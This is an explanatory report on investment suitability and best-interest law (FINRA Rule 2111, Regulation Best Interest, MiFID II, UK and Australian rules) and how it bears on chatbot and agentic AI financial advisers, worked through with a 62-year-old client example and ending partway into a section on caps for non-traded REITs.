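# Financial suitability law and user-specific constraints for AI advisers

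## Suitability rules and why they matter for AI advisers

Suitability is the legal requirement that investment advice fit the person who receives it. A broker who recommends a fund must have grounds for thinking that it matches the client's circumstances, aims and willingness to take risk. The broker therefore first has to collect the facts that make up the client's investment profile: age, savings, what the money is for, when the client will want it, how much cash the client needs in the meantime, and how much risk the client will accept. Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union all enforce some version of the requirement and have spent decades checking whether firms meet it.

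Suitability law matters for AI because many people now ask chatbots questions they might once have asked a broker, and some AI systems can also place trades. An AI adviser with millions of users needs risk limits that differ from user to user, and someone has to be able to check afterwards whether it kept to them. Suitability law is one of the longest-running attempts to write such limits down.

### A client whose answer and facts disagree

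Suppose a 62-year-old client has $400,000 in savings, plans to retire in three years, and needs $60,000 in cash within a year. The client ticks "above-average risk" on the adviser's questionnaire.

An adviser who relied on the tick alone might put 90% of the money in shares. If shares then fell by 35% before the $60,000 was due, and the rest held its value, the $360,000 in shares would shrink to $234,000. With only $40,000 outside shares, the client would have to sell another $20,000 of them at the low price to pay the bill. That would leave $214,000, with retirement two or three years off. Without the fall, the client would have had $340,000 after paying the bill, and getting back to that amount would take a gain of 59%. A 35-year-old with the same portfolio and no bill to pay would need a gain of 46%, and would have three decades of wages and market returns to help them recover.

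The client may have answered the questionnaire honestly, but "risk" covers two different things. Risk tolerance is how much risk a client is willing to take. The tick is evidence of that, though imperfect, since people's answers can shift from one sitting to the next. Risk capacity is how much a client can lose and still meet essential needs. It depends on the other facts in the profile, and for this client it is low. Someone can stay calm through a 30% loss they cannot afford, and a well-paid 30-year-old may be unable to stand a drop in their account balance that they could afford.

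Combining the ticked answer and the facts into a "medium" risk score does not help much, because a medium-risk fund can also fall in the month when the $60,000 is due.

### Recommendations and the duties attached to them

Suitability rules apply to recommendations, meaning suggestions specific enough that the client could reasonably act on them. "Move $100,000 of your savings into this share fund" is a recommendation, while "Shares have returned more than bonds over long periods" is general information. Chatbots often produce something in between, such as a suggested split between shares and bonds for "someone in your position", and the legal tests for whether this counts as a recommendation vary by country.

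Many advisers also owe a stricter best-interest duty, which requires them to act in the client's best interest and not put their own first. Suppose two bond funds hold nearly the same bonds and both fit the client, but one charges 0.2% a year while the other charges 1.2% and passes part of that to the adviser as commission. On $340,000, the difference is $3,400 a year. Under a suitability duty alone, the adviser may be able to defend choosing the more expensive fund because it fits the client, but a best-interest duty means the commission cannot be the reason for the choice. Applying either duty requires an accurate profile of the client.

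### Robo-advisers, language models and agents

A robo-adviser uses a fixed program to turn questionnaire answers into a portfolio. Two clients who give the same answers get the same portfolio, and an examiner can read the program to see why. But the program uses only what the form collects. If the form has no field for cash needed within a year, the portfolio will not account for the $60,000.

A language-model adviser is a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, that gives investment advice in conversation. It can consider almost anything the client types, including the $60,000, but often nobody requires the client to provide that information. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had 1,000 US adults write their own requests for guidance and ran the requests through GPT-5.2 in a simulation of people's financial lives. The advice was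 mostly sensible by the standards of economic theory. It favored broad stock funds and a stock allocation that declines with age after 45. The advice also varied with what people wrote. A more structured prompt, with fuller financial details and an explicit reference to the user's best interest, produced plans that kept spending steadier over time. The researchers also point out that developers build robo-advisers, unlike general-purpose language models, to improve households' financial decisions.

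AI advisers can now get some of the missing facts automatically. ChatGPT users on paid plans have been able to connect bank and card accounts since May and June 2026, according to *The Money Prompt*, a study by the payments news and research company PYMNTS, and Claude and Perplexity gained similar links that spring. Balances and past transactions help, but they don't include future bills or a retirement date.

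An agentic adviser can also act for the client, for example by placing trades. This removes a safeguard of conversational advice, where a person has to read the suggestion and act on it themselves.

### How many people ask AI about money

Choukhmane and colleagues write that around half of adults in both the United States and Britain say they use language models for financial guidance. The original surveys support that figure only under a broad definition of "financial guidance".

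The British number comes from a Lloyds Banking Group survey conducted online, by phone and in person, according to Finextra's *28m Brits use AI tools to help manage their money*. Lloyds found that 56% of adults had used AI in the past year for budgeting, saving or information about money, according to TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI* (2025). MoneyAge's *28 million adults using AI tools for managing money* reports that 37% of those users turned to AI for investment research and recommendations, or about one British adult in five.

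The American figure comes from a July 2025 survey of 4,000 consumers by the market research firm JD Power. *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices* reports that 51% had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the past three months, but it is unclear whether this is 51% of all consumers or only of those who use AI. Slides on the same survey (JD Power, 2025) also put the share of consumers who use AI tools for anything at all at 51%. Both figures can describe all consumers only if practically every AI user had asked about money. That is unlikely, because 27% of respondents said they never use AI for banking and financial services. This 27% cannot be a share of all consumers if 49% of them use no AI, so at least one of the questions seems to have gone only to AI users. If the headline question did too, about 26% of all consumers had used AI for financial advice or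 information.

Later surveys give both high and low figures. JD Power's *Retail Banks Expand Financial Advice but Struggle to Drive Sustained Customer Engagement* (2026) found that 53% of bank customers had turned to AI for financial advice in the past three months. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* reports a figure of 55% from TD Bank's 2026 survey of 2,500 Americans, up from 10% a year before. A fivefold rise in one year is hard to reconcile with JD Power's figures, and a change in the question or the sample may explain some of it. PYMNTS, with 31,447 responses over thirteen monthly waves, found a much lower rate. Between May and September 2026, an average of 24% of US consumers said they had used generative AI for money management in the previous twelve months.

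The wording of a survey question matters at least as much as its timing. JD Power's *U.S. Consumers Increasingly Turn to Non-Bank Sources for Financial Advice* reports that when people were asked in September 2025 which sources they typically consult for financial advice, only 14% named AI and 26% named a financial adviser. So "about half" is a fair figure for people who have recently asked AI something about money, if the question is worded broadly and JD Power's headline is taken at face value. About a quarter is a safer figure for Americans who use AI to manage their money. Either figure means tens of millions of people, and many of them follow the advice they get. White, who runs JD Power's financial research, reported in June 2026 that 41% of Canadian AI users ask it for financial advice and 73% act on it.

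Far fewer people want AI to act for them. Only 10% of British adults would let an AI assistant buy and sell investments for them, according to a September 2026 survey by the research company Attest, described in *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026). In the United States, PYMNTS found that 16% were interested in letting AI manage their money directly, down from 20% in late 2025.

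### Agents that retail clients can already use

Public, an American brokerage, began rolling out AI agents on March 31, 2026 (Public, 2026). A customer describes a strategy in ordinary language, and the agent monitors the markets, moves money and trades to carry it out.

Robinhood, a larger brokerage, followed on May 27 with a service for customers who already had an AI agent. They can connect it to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI systems to outside services (Robinhood, 2026). By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for their agents, and Robinhood announced Robinhood Agents, a version inside its app that needs no technical skill (Robinhood, 2026). Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would get access that week, but Robinhood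 said the app version was "coming soon" to eligible US customers. The 150,000 early accounts equal about half a percent of the customer base.

Robinhood's agent can trade only with money the customer has moved into a dedicated account. The customer can cap how much it trades at a time. In the new version, the customer approves each trade by default but can switch that off.

None of these controls depends on who the customer is. If the 62-year-old moves all $400,000 into the dedicated account and turns off approvals, the agent can put the $60,000 into shares without breaking any of them. *Agents at the Gate* (LexBlog, 2026) explains that a connected agent can see balances, positions and order history across all the customer's accounts. But the agent would learn about the $60,000 only if the customer mentioned it. Robinhood leaves suitability to the customer. In its May disclosures for connected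 agents, it declines to guarantee the "accuracy, completeness, or suitability of any agent output", and a spokesperson told Finance Magnates, for *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, that customers are solely responsible for what their agents do. Roberts reports that the company does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and that it likens following an agent's suggestion to asking a friend.

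Lawyers writing on LexBlog consider it unsettled whether an AI agent gives "investment advice" under US law and, if it does, whether the adviser is the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) summarizes Joe Hall's argument that the difficulty arises because legal categories assume advice comes from humans working in firms under supervision. In Britain, Carolan, a partner at Reed Smith, notes that the head of the Financial Conduct Authority has suggested that the regulator will have to adapt its framework.

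The law is clearer for registered firms. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) warns them that using agentic tools without meaningful human review creates significant compliance risk under existing rules. More firms will have to address this risk soon. Morgan Stanley, for example, planned a summer 2026 test of digital assistants that talk to wealth-management clients, according to Saurack's *Compliance Insights for Broker-Dealers in the Age of AI* (2026).

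### Writing a limit for one client

The boundary around Robinhood's dedicated account is a hard constraint, meaning a condition that no action may break. The 62-year-old needs a different one, that the $60,000 stays in cash. A trade that would leave only $55,000 in cash is prohibited, even if its expected profit is very large.

The client would also prefer lower volatility, meaning smaller swings in the portfolio's value. This preference is a weighted objective, which the adviser scores and trades off against others, so enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5% a year with volatility of 8%, and another 6% with volatility of 12%. If the adviser deducts 0.2 points of return for each point of volatility, the portfolios score 3.4 and 3.6, and the adviser chooses the riskier one. If the deduction is 0.3 points, they score 2.6 and 2.4, and the adviser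 chooses the safer one. The tick for "above-average risk" is a reason to choose the smaller deduction, but not to release any of the $60,000. An adviser that combines both facts into a single risk score loses this distinction.

A constraint that differs for each user must be written precisely enough to be followed and checked. Even a simple one like "never touch the $60,000" leaves open whether a money-market fund counts as cash, whether the money may serve as collateral for a loan, and what happens once the client has paid part of the bill. A usable version might say that until the client confirms full payment, cash in the account, after deducting unsettled purchases, must not fall below $60,000 minus whatever the client has already paid. A program can test that before every order, and an examiner can check it a year later from the account records.

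The client's retirement is harder to account for. A person three years from retiring should not risk too large a loss, but the profile contains no figure for "too large". Someone has to choose one and be able to explain the choice to the client and to an examiner.

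## Legal definitions of advice that fits the client

The general suitability tests list the facts an adviser must collect, require a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation fits those facts, and rule out a few outcomes. They don't specify how much a 62-year-old, for example, can afford to lose. The American and European tests use much the same facts but differ on what happens when some are missing.

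### The American test for brokers

The standard American text is Rule 2111 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. FINRA's *2111. Suitability* lists nine factors in a customer's investment profile: age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, investment objectives, investment experience, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance. The profile also includes anything else the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation. A broker must make a reasonable effort to obtain and analyze all nine factors, except any it has a documented reason to think are irrelevant.

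The rule has three parts. The first, reasonable-basis suitability, requires a broker to understand a product's risks and rewards well enough to believe that it suits at least some investors. A broker who recommends a product without that understanding breaks the rule, even if the product performs well.

Customer-specific suitability concerns whether a product fits the particular customer's profile. A related provision prohibits brokers from making a recommendation unless they have a reasonable basis to believe that the customer can financially meet the commitment.

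Quantitative suitability concerns a series of trades. Suppose a broker persuades the 62-year-old to switch $340,000 between two similar bond funds every month, at a cost of 0.5% per switch. Either fund might suit the client, but the switching would cost about $20,000 a year. FINRA lists turnover and costs among the possible signs of excessive trading, but no single test is decisive.

FINRA defines risk tolerance more broadly than this report has so far. Its answers to questions about the rule describe it as a customer's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for greater potential returns. Ability to lose money is risk capacity, so a broker's single "risk tolerance" score may combine capacity with willingness. Capacity also enters the American test separately, through the customer's financial situation and liquidity needs, but only if the broker looks at those factors as well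 as the score.

Brokers can generally rely on what customers tell them, but may not be able to if the questions were confusing, the customer shows clear signs of diminished capacity, or other red flags suggest that an answer is wrong.

### What Regulation Best Interest changed

On June 30, 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest replaced Rule 2111 for most recommendations to ordinary American investors. The regulation applies when a broker makes a recommendation to a person who will use it mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Rule 2111 still covers recommendations to pension funds and other institutions, and to people who want the advice for some other purpose, such as running a small business.

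Regulation Best Interest keeps the nine factors and the three-part structure but raises the standard in each part from "suitable" to "in the best interest" of the customer. Brokers must consider costs alongside risks and rewards, and must not put their own interest ahead of the customer's. They must also disclose conflicts of interest and have policies for dealing with them. With the two bond funds described earlier, the broker now has to weigh the 1.2% fee and be able to justify it.

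The 2020 changes also made it easier to act against excessive trading. The old quantitative test applied only to a broker who had actual or de facto control over the customer's account. A regulator had to prove this control, and could establish de facto control by showing that the customer routinely followed the broker's recommendations without being able to evaluate them. Regulation Best Interest has no control condition, and FINRA removed the one in Rule 2111 at the same time.

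This matters for AI advisers that propose trades and wait for approval. Suppose a broker's app recommends 40 trades a month and the user taps "approve" on each. Under the old test, the broker could have argued that the user controlled the account because the user was free to refuse, but that is no longer a defense.

### The duty of care of an investment adviser

American law treats brokers and investment advisers separately. Legally, an investment adviser is a person or firm in the business of giving advice about securities for pay. Advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. In June 2019, the SEC published an interpretation of that duty, which consists of a duty of loyalty and a duty of care. The duty of care includes giving advice in the client's best interest, seeking good execution of trades when the adviser chooses the broker, and monitoring the client's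 situation throughout the relationship.

An adviser to a retail client must make a reasonable inquiry into the client's finances, goals, investment experience and financial sophistication, and must keep that information up to date. The old advice may no longer fit once the 62-year-old has paid the $60,000 bill or decided to work until 70. Regulation Best Interest, by contrast, applies at the time of each recommendation, and a broker who has not agreed to monitor an account generally has no duty to do so.

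The SEC also considers an investment in the context of the client's portfolio. A derivative may be in a cautious client's best interest if it offsets a risk the client already has, even though a speculative derivative held on its own may be unsuitable for the same client. An automated rule that blocks every product above a set risk score would not account for this difference.

The client and adviser can agree to narrow the scope of the relationship, for example to a single retirement account, but they cannot waive the fiduciary duty altogether.

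### The European test

The European Union's test is in Article 25(2) of its Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II). A firm that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio must obtain the necessary information about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses) and investment objectives (including risk tolerance). Its recommendations must accord with the client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses.

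The EU text therefore separates risk capacity from risk tolerance. Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which fills in the details, keeps them apart by giving three conditions that a transaction must meet:

- It meets the client's objectives, including risk tolerance.
- The client can financially bear the risks.
- The client has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks.

A transaction has to meet all three conditions, so a client's enthusiasm for risk cannot make up for an inability to afford losses. The conditions work much like hard constraints, although someone still has to judge whether each one is met.

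Under the regulation, the information a firm collects on a client's financial situation must include regular income, assets and regular financial commitments, where relevant. For knowledge and experience, Article 55 covers the products the client is familiar with, the client's past trading, and the client's education and profession. A firm may rely on the client's answers unless it knows, or ought to know, that they are manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. Under Article 54, giving advice through an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for the suitability assessment.

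The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) sets out how it expects firms to apply these rules in guidelines that have been in force since October 2023. It discourages questions that rely on clients to assess themselves. For example, a firm could ask how large a loss clients would accept over a given period instead of whether they are comfortable with risk. ESMA also expects firms to look for contradictions between answers, such as little investment experience combined with an aggressive attitude to risk, and to resolve them with the client. A firm should likewise follow up when a client three years from retirement chooses "above-average risk".

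The Retail Investment Strategy, a large revision of EU investor protection law, is close to completion. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. According to the European Commission, the package amends MiFID II and other directives. The member states' ambassadors approved the final text on June 5, 2026, as Roux (2026) reported in *EU retail investment deal approved by national ambassadors*, but the European Parliament must still confirm it. The law firm Matheson gave an indicative date of September 2026 for the vote and publication. ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, expects the new rules to apply about 24 months after they enter into force. Even on Matheson's timetable, firms would work under the present rules until about autumn 2028. The law firm Linklaters lists "value for money" requirements among the main changes, under which firms will have to compare investment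 products with similar products.

### When an adviser must recommend nothing

Article 54 of the EU regulation contains two prohibitions that are important for automated advice. A firm must not make a recommendation if it does not obtain the information that the suitability test requires. If none of its products or services is suitable for the client, it must not recommend any, and a firm that manages the client's portfolio must not trade.

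If a firm offers only three share funds, a program could score and rank them for the 62-year-old's $60,000. The top-ranked fund would still be unsuitable, because even the least volatile share fund could fall in value before the bill is due. An adviser built only to pick the highest score would recommend it anyway. To comply with the EU rule, the adviser also needs a suitability test that all the options can fail, and a way to return no recommendation.

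The American rules have a similar effect but leave more room for judgment. Under Rule 2111, a broker can recommend something only if it knows enough about the customer to have a reasonable basis for the recommendation. FINRA allows a broker to make a recommendation without some of the nine factors if it knows enough from the others, but the broker cannot make assumptions about facts the customer has declined to provide. For example, if a customer won't say what investments they hold elsewhere, the broker cannot assume they have a cash reserve at another bank.

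The two approaches differ less than they seem to, because the EU test requires only the "necessary" information, which depends partly on the product and service. A firm needs to know less about a client to recommend a simple cash fund than to recommend a portfolio of derivatives. But EU firms start from a written prohibition, which a developer can turn into a check more easily than a general instruction to be reasonable.

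Neither version stops clients from buying an unsuitable product on their own. When an EU client places an order without advice, the firm generally checks only whether the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the product, and it can skip even that check for some simple products. An agentic adviser makes the distinction between advised and unadvised trades less clear. It resembles an ordinary trading app if it only carries out a customer's precise order, but if it decides what to buy at its own discretion, it looks more like portfolio management, where suitability applies to the decision to trade.

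### British and Australian differences

Britain kept the MiFID II test when it left the EU, so its core suitability rules are nearly the same as the EU's. It has since added the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It has also created a service called targeted support, in which firms make recommendations designed for groups of people with common characteristics. For example, a firm might suggest a type of fund to people with large cash savings and no investments, without assessing each person's full circumstances.

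Australia's Corporations Act requires anyone who gives a retail client personal advice to act in the client's best interests and give advice that is appropriate for them. If the client's information is plainly incomplete or inaccurate, the adviser should make reasonable inquiries. If gaps remain, the adviser can still give advice that meets the other duties, but has to warn the client about the gaps and tell them to consider whether the advice is appropriate. An Australian firm's AI adviser might therefore continue with a warning when a necessary fact is missing, while an EU firm's would have to stop under EU law.

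### Applying the tests to the 62-year-old

Suppose an American broker recommends that the client put 90% of the $400,000 in a broad share fund. The recommendation passes the reasonable-basis test because such a fund suits many investors, but it fails the customer-specific test because it leaves only $40,000 outside shares to pay the $60,000 bill.

The broker should also have noticed that the tick for "above-average risk" conflicts with the other facts. When a customer's objectives appear inconsistent, FINRA expects the firm to clarify what the customer wants and, if necessary, reconcile the objectives. One way to do so is to use separate accounts, which FINRA allows to have different profiles if the firm has evidence that the customer intends this. The client could keep $60,000 in an account with a one-year horizon and no risk tolerance, and put the other $340,000 in a retirement account.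 The broker couldn't then use facts from one account's profile to justify an unsuitable recommendation in the other.

The 90% recommendation fails the EU test because the client could not bear the potential losses, whatever their risk tolerance. Before recommending a portfolio for the remaining $340,000, an EU firm would also have to ask about the client's income, regular commitments and investment experience, which are unknown. A careful American broker would ask as well, since several of the nine factors are missing.

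Suppose the client replies that they have owned share funds for twenty years, and that a pension will cover most but not all of their essential spending. One adviser recommends putting 30% of the $340,000 in shares, and another recommends 60%. If shares fell by 35% and the rest held its value, the first portfolio would lose $35,700 and the second $71,400. Both advisers have collected the right facts, set aside the cash and avoided any obvious mismatch, and each could probably defend the choice as reasonable. Neither the American nor the European test has a formula for choosing between 30% and 60%.

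### Arguments for and against leaving the weighing open

FINRA lets the importance of each factor depend on the circumstances of the case. The main argument for this approach is that the same fact matters more for some clients than for others. Tax status, for example, can determine which bonds a high earner should buy but makes little difference to someone who pays no tax.

One of FINRA's examples is sensible as a generalization but can go wrong as a fixed rule. FINRA suggests that a firm might treat liquidity needs as irrelevant for customers to whom it will recommend only liquid securities. A share fund that the client can sell in a day is liquid in this sense, so a developer who coded the example as a rule might drop the liquidity question from a service that offers only such funds. The 62-year-old could sell at any time, but perhaps for 35% less than they paid. To protect the $60,000,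 the program would have to detect the bill through another factor, such as time horizon or financial needs.

Australia's experience also counts against detailed instructions. Its Corporations Act gave advisers a list of steps they could follow to show they had met the best-interests duty. Michelle Levy's Quality of Advice Review, which the government published in 2023, recommended removing the steps, partly because they had encouraged advisers to focus on process instead of the quality of their advice. The government said later that year it would remove them.

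The argument against an open standard is that nobody can check a recommendation against it, because it never states how much each fact should count. A client who loses money cannot easily tell whether putting 60% in shares was a mistake or bad luck. An examiner reviewing the file may judge the adviser too harshly after a crash or too leniently after a boom. Two similar clients of the same firm can also get quite different portfolios.

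These problems are worse for AI advisers. A human adviser with an odd view of risk affects perhaps a few hundred clients, while an AI adviser with the same view could affect millions. Software also always applies some weighting to the facts. A robo-adviser's developers choose its weights, while a language model's training and prompt produce a weighting even if nobody wrote it down. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Greg Davies, head of behavioral finance at the advisory technology firm Oxford Risk, says that firms will need "auditable suitability logic" as AI moves from recommending to acting.

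The two arguments are largely compatible. A regulator can decline to set one formula for everybody and still require each firm to state the method its software uses, so that an examiner can test the software against that method. The prohibitions need less interpretation. Checking for missing information or for the $60,000 does not require deciding whether 30% or 60% is the better share allocation.

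### Which AI advisers British rules cover

These duties apply only to certain kinds of firms and activities, and it is unclear how many AI advisers they cover. Britain has examined this question in the most detail. The board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). Mills published the results in July.

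The British system regulates activities, whoever carries them out. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of a dentist, who would need authorization to give regulated investment advice by way of business, just as a bank or technology company would. The review argues that general-purpose chatbots strain this system because they can influence people's decisions without clearly carrying out a regulated activity. They can also give recommendations that are more personal than targeted support allows. Regulated firms complained to the review that the rules prevent them from offering similar help, while unregulated AI platforms may have comparable influence without the same obligations.

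Mills also sees benefits in this. Only about 9% of British consumers receive traditional regulated advice, and chatbots could help many of the others. But companies may add referral fees, paid placement and similar arrangements to their chatbots, and a business much like regulated advice could then develop outside the rules. Mills recommended that the FCA review the use and effects of general-purpose language models within three to six months, or by January 6, 2027 at the latest. The longer-term recommendations include asking the government for new powers.

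The FCA responded in October with *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), a speech by its chief data, information and intelligence officer. Rusu announced that the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The FCA holds that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it. Rusu asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" but set no deadline.

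The legal position is more debatable than that division suggests. Under the Regulated Activities Order 2001, most authorized firms give regulated investment advice only when they make a personal recommendation. The definition for unauthorized companies is wider and can include advice on the merits of buying a particular investment, even if it is not tailored to the recipient. A chatbot that recommends a named share fund to the 62-year-old comes close to meeting this definition. But the company must also be carrying on the business of giving such advice, and people may use its chatbot mostly for homework, recipes and computer code. The dispute is therefore largely about whether advice has to be the purpose of the product, or if it is enough that a commercial product gives advice very often.

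Disclaimers would address a real misunderstanding. In a survey for the FCA, only 40% of consumers recognized that they would have no formal recourse after acting on a general-purpose AI tool's advice. EconoTimes reports that in a separate FCA survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. A disclaimer could correct that belief, but it would not make the advice suitable, so the 62-year-old could read and understand it and still lose part of the $60,000.

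For now, the FCA plans no extra regulations for AI and intends to rely on its existing frameworks. Sara Woodroffe, its head of consumer investments, told Professional Adviser that the regulator would not advocate legislative change, despite the risks (*FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with Mills's longer-term proposal for new powers, some of which Parliament would have to grant.

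Agents that trade are more likely to need authorization than chatbots that only talk. In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agentic products. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some of these products may need authorization at launch and others may come within the rules as they develop. The FCA's main concern is agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

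Mills also expects the existing rules to work less well as people hand over more control. The review describes five roles for the human: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The rules continue to work in the first three, where AI assists or recommends and a person decides. They work less well when the person only approves what the AI has prepared, or watches while it acts. Robinhood's customers can move from approver to observer by switching off trade approvals.

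### Which AI advisers American rules cover

In the United States, the rules clearly cover registered firms that use AI. FINRA reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to their use of generative AI as they do to other technology. SEC staff said in 2017 that robo-advisers registered as investment advisers owe the usual fiduciary duty. The staff suggested that they consider whether their questionnaires collect enough information and whether their systems flag inconsistent answers. In 2023, the SEC proposed stricter rules for conflicts of interest in firms' predictive software, but it withdrew them in June 2025.

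The law is less clear for general-purpose chatbot companies. Regulation Best Interest applies only to brokers and the people who work for them, so it does not cover a company that merely runs a chatbot. The company could still be an investment adviser if it is in the business of advising people about securities for compensation, and a paid subscription might count as compensation. The Investment Advisers Act excludes genuine publishers, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to investment newsletters because their advice was impersonal. A chatbot is less like a publisher because it can answer one user's question about a $60,000 bill, but the company can reply that investment advice is not its business.

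A broker's legal duties for an agent it hosts depend largely on whether the agent's output counts as the broker's recommendation. In deciding whether a broker has made a recommendation, the SEC considers whether the message could reasonably be viewed as a call to action and how closely it is tailored to the customer. FINRA's suitability rule excludes general educational material and some model portfolios if they do not recommend particular securities.

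Robinhood's disclaimer of suitability would not protect it if its agent's output counted as a recommendation by the company. Brokers cannot disclaim their responsibilities under Rule 2111, and federal securities law does not let customers waive a broker's obligations under Regulation Best Interest. Robinhood's better argument is that the customer chose the agent, wrote its instructions and decided how much freedom to give it. That argument is weaker when Robinhood supplies the agent than when the customer connects an outside one.

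FINRA explains that it and the SEC have held that a broker who trades for customers without informing them has implicitly recommended those trades. These decisions could also matter when an agent trades without approval. They may not apply if the customer deliberately switched off approvals, because that customer chose to let the agent trade without asking. But under a separate 2019 SEC interpretation, a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account generally cannot rely on the exemption that keeps brokers from being treated as investment advisers, and so would owe the customer an adviser's fiduciary duty.

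## Fixed numerical limits in suitability law

The general tests cannot settle whether the 62-year-old should hold 30% or 60% in shares. In a few areas where such tests proved hard to apply, regulators have added numerical limits. Breaching some of these limits only raises a suspicion of bad advice, which the firm can try to rebut. Other limits block a purchase even if the client and the adviser both want it.

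### Rules and standards

Legal theorists call an open test a standard and a fixed one a rule. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, while "drive no faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or regulator gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules therefore take more effort to write, while standards take more effort to apply, because each adviser has to work out what the law requires and each examiner has to do so again.

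Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends largely on how often it is applied. Suppose a rule costs $2 million more to write than a standard but $40 less to apply to each recommendation. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 50,000 recommendations, and an AI adviser with millions of users could make that many in a day.

This calculation leaves out the errors a rule can produce. A rule can be overinclusive, blocking harmless actions, or underinclusive, permitting harmful ones. A rule against putting more than 10% of one's savings into a hard-to-sell fund would stop a rich pensioner who will never need the cash. It would also let someone else invest up to 10%, even if they owe that money to a hospital next month.

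Kaplow, however, treats a law's complexity as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. A cap that varied with age, income and upcoming bills would still be a rule if lawmakers fixed the formula in advance. Software makes a complicated formula easy to apply, but someone still has to decide what goes into it.

### Two figures for excessive trading

The American rules on excessive trading, found in the quantitative part of Rule 2111 and its counterpart in Regulation Best Interest, set a standard but no numerical threshold. In disciplinary decisions, the SEC has treated an annual turnover rate of 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% as a general sign of excessive trading.

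The turnover rate is the value of a year's purchases divided by the average equity in the account, where equity means the account's value minus any money borrowed against it. The cost-to-equity ratio is a year's commissions, fees and interest on borrowed money, divided by the same average equity.

Suppose an account has average equity of $100,000. Over a year, the customer follows the broker's recommendations to buy $800,000 of securities and pays $22,000 in costs. The turnover rate is 8 and the cost-to-equity ratio is 22%, both above their thresholds. The investments would have to return 22% before costs for the customer to break even, which is more than double the long-run average for American shares. Examiners convert figures for shorter periods to annual rates, so purchases of $200,000 in three months would also give a turnover rate of 8.

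The firm can still argue that the trading suited the customer. The duty covers only recommended trades, so if $300,000 of the purchases were the customer's own idea, the turnover rate on the rest is 5. Or the firm might show that half the purchases were three-month Treasury bills, which the customer bought at almost no cost to replace maturing ones. It would then have to explain what the $22,000 was for. An experienced customer may also have wanted a speculative strategy and understood its cost. The account's profit is a poor defense, because the customer might have made more with fewer trades.

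These arguments depend on records, such as order tickets that show whether the broker or the customer suggested a trade. Under its guidance on Rule 2111, FINRA does not generally require a written reason for every recommendation. A broker who recommends shares in a large, established company, for example, would usually not need one. But the lack of a written reason becomes a problem if the trade's suitability is not obvious. Good paperwork does not make an unsuitable recommendation suitable. A FINRA disciplinary panel decides whether the firm's explanation is good enough, and the SEC and federal courts can review the decision.

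A broker with a turnover rate of 6.1 has not necessarily broken the rule. Trading can also be excessive below the thresholds. In a 1995 decision about the broker Thomas Bandyk, for example, the SEC found excessive trading at cost-to-equity ratios between 12.1% and 18.0%.

The two figures can also give conflicting results, especially when trading is cheap. The cost-to-equity ratio equals the turnover rate multiplied by the average cost per dollar of purchases, which was 2.75 cents in the example. An AI agent at a commission-free broker might have a turnover rate of 50 and costs of only 0.1 cents per dollar. Its cost-to-equity ratio would be 5%, far below the threshold, but its turnover would be more than eight times the usual warning level. An examiner would still have to judge whether so much trading made sense for this customer.

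### The American cap on hard-to-sell property trusts

A real estate investment trust (REIT) owns or finances income-producing property and sells shares to investors. Investors can sell shares in a listed REIT on an exchange, but investors in a non-traded REIT mostly have to rely on the REIT to buy their shares back.

State regulators have responded to this problem by capping how much one person can invest. They coordinate their rules through the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA). In its request for comments on the cap, NASAA (2025) said that most non-traded REITs offer to buy back up to 5% of their total value each quarter, but their boards can reduce or suspend these programs. Starwood, the second-largest non-traded REIT, had cut its limit from 5% to 1%. REITs had also been the third most common type of security in investors' arbitration complaints in each of the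 previous three years.

Many states already had their own limits, though not all were binding. Iowa prohibited investors from putting more than 10% of their liquid net worth into such REITs, while Kansas only recommended a limit. At least 16 states had caps comparable to the one NASAA eventually adopted, according to the Washington Department of Financial Institutions' *WSR 26-04-028* (2026), the state's proposal to adopt the cap.

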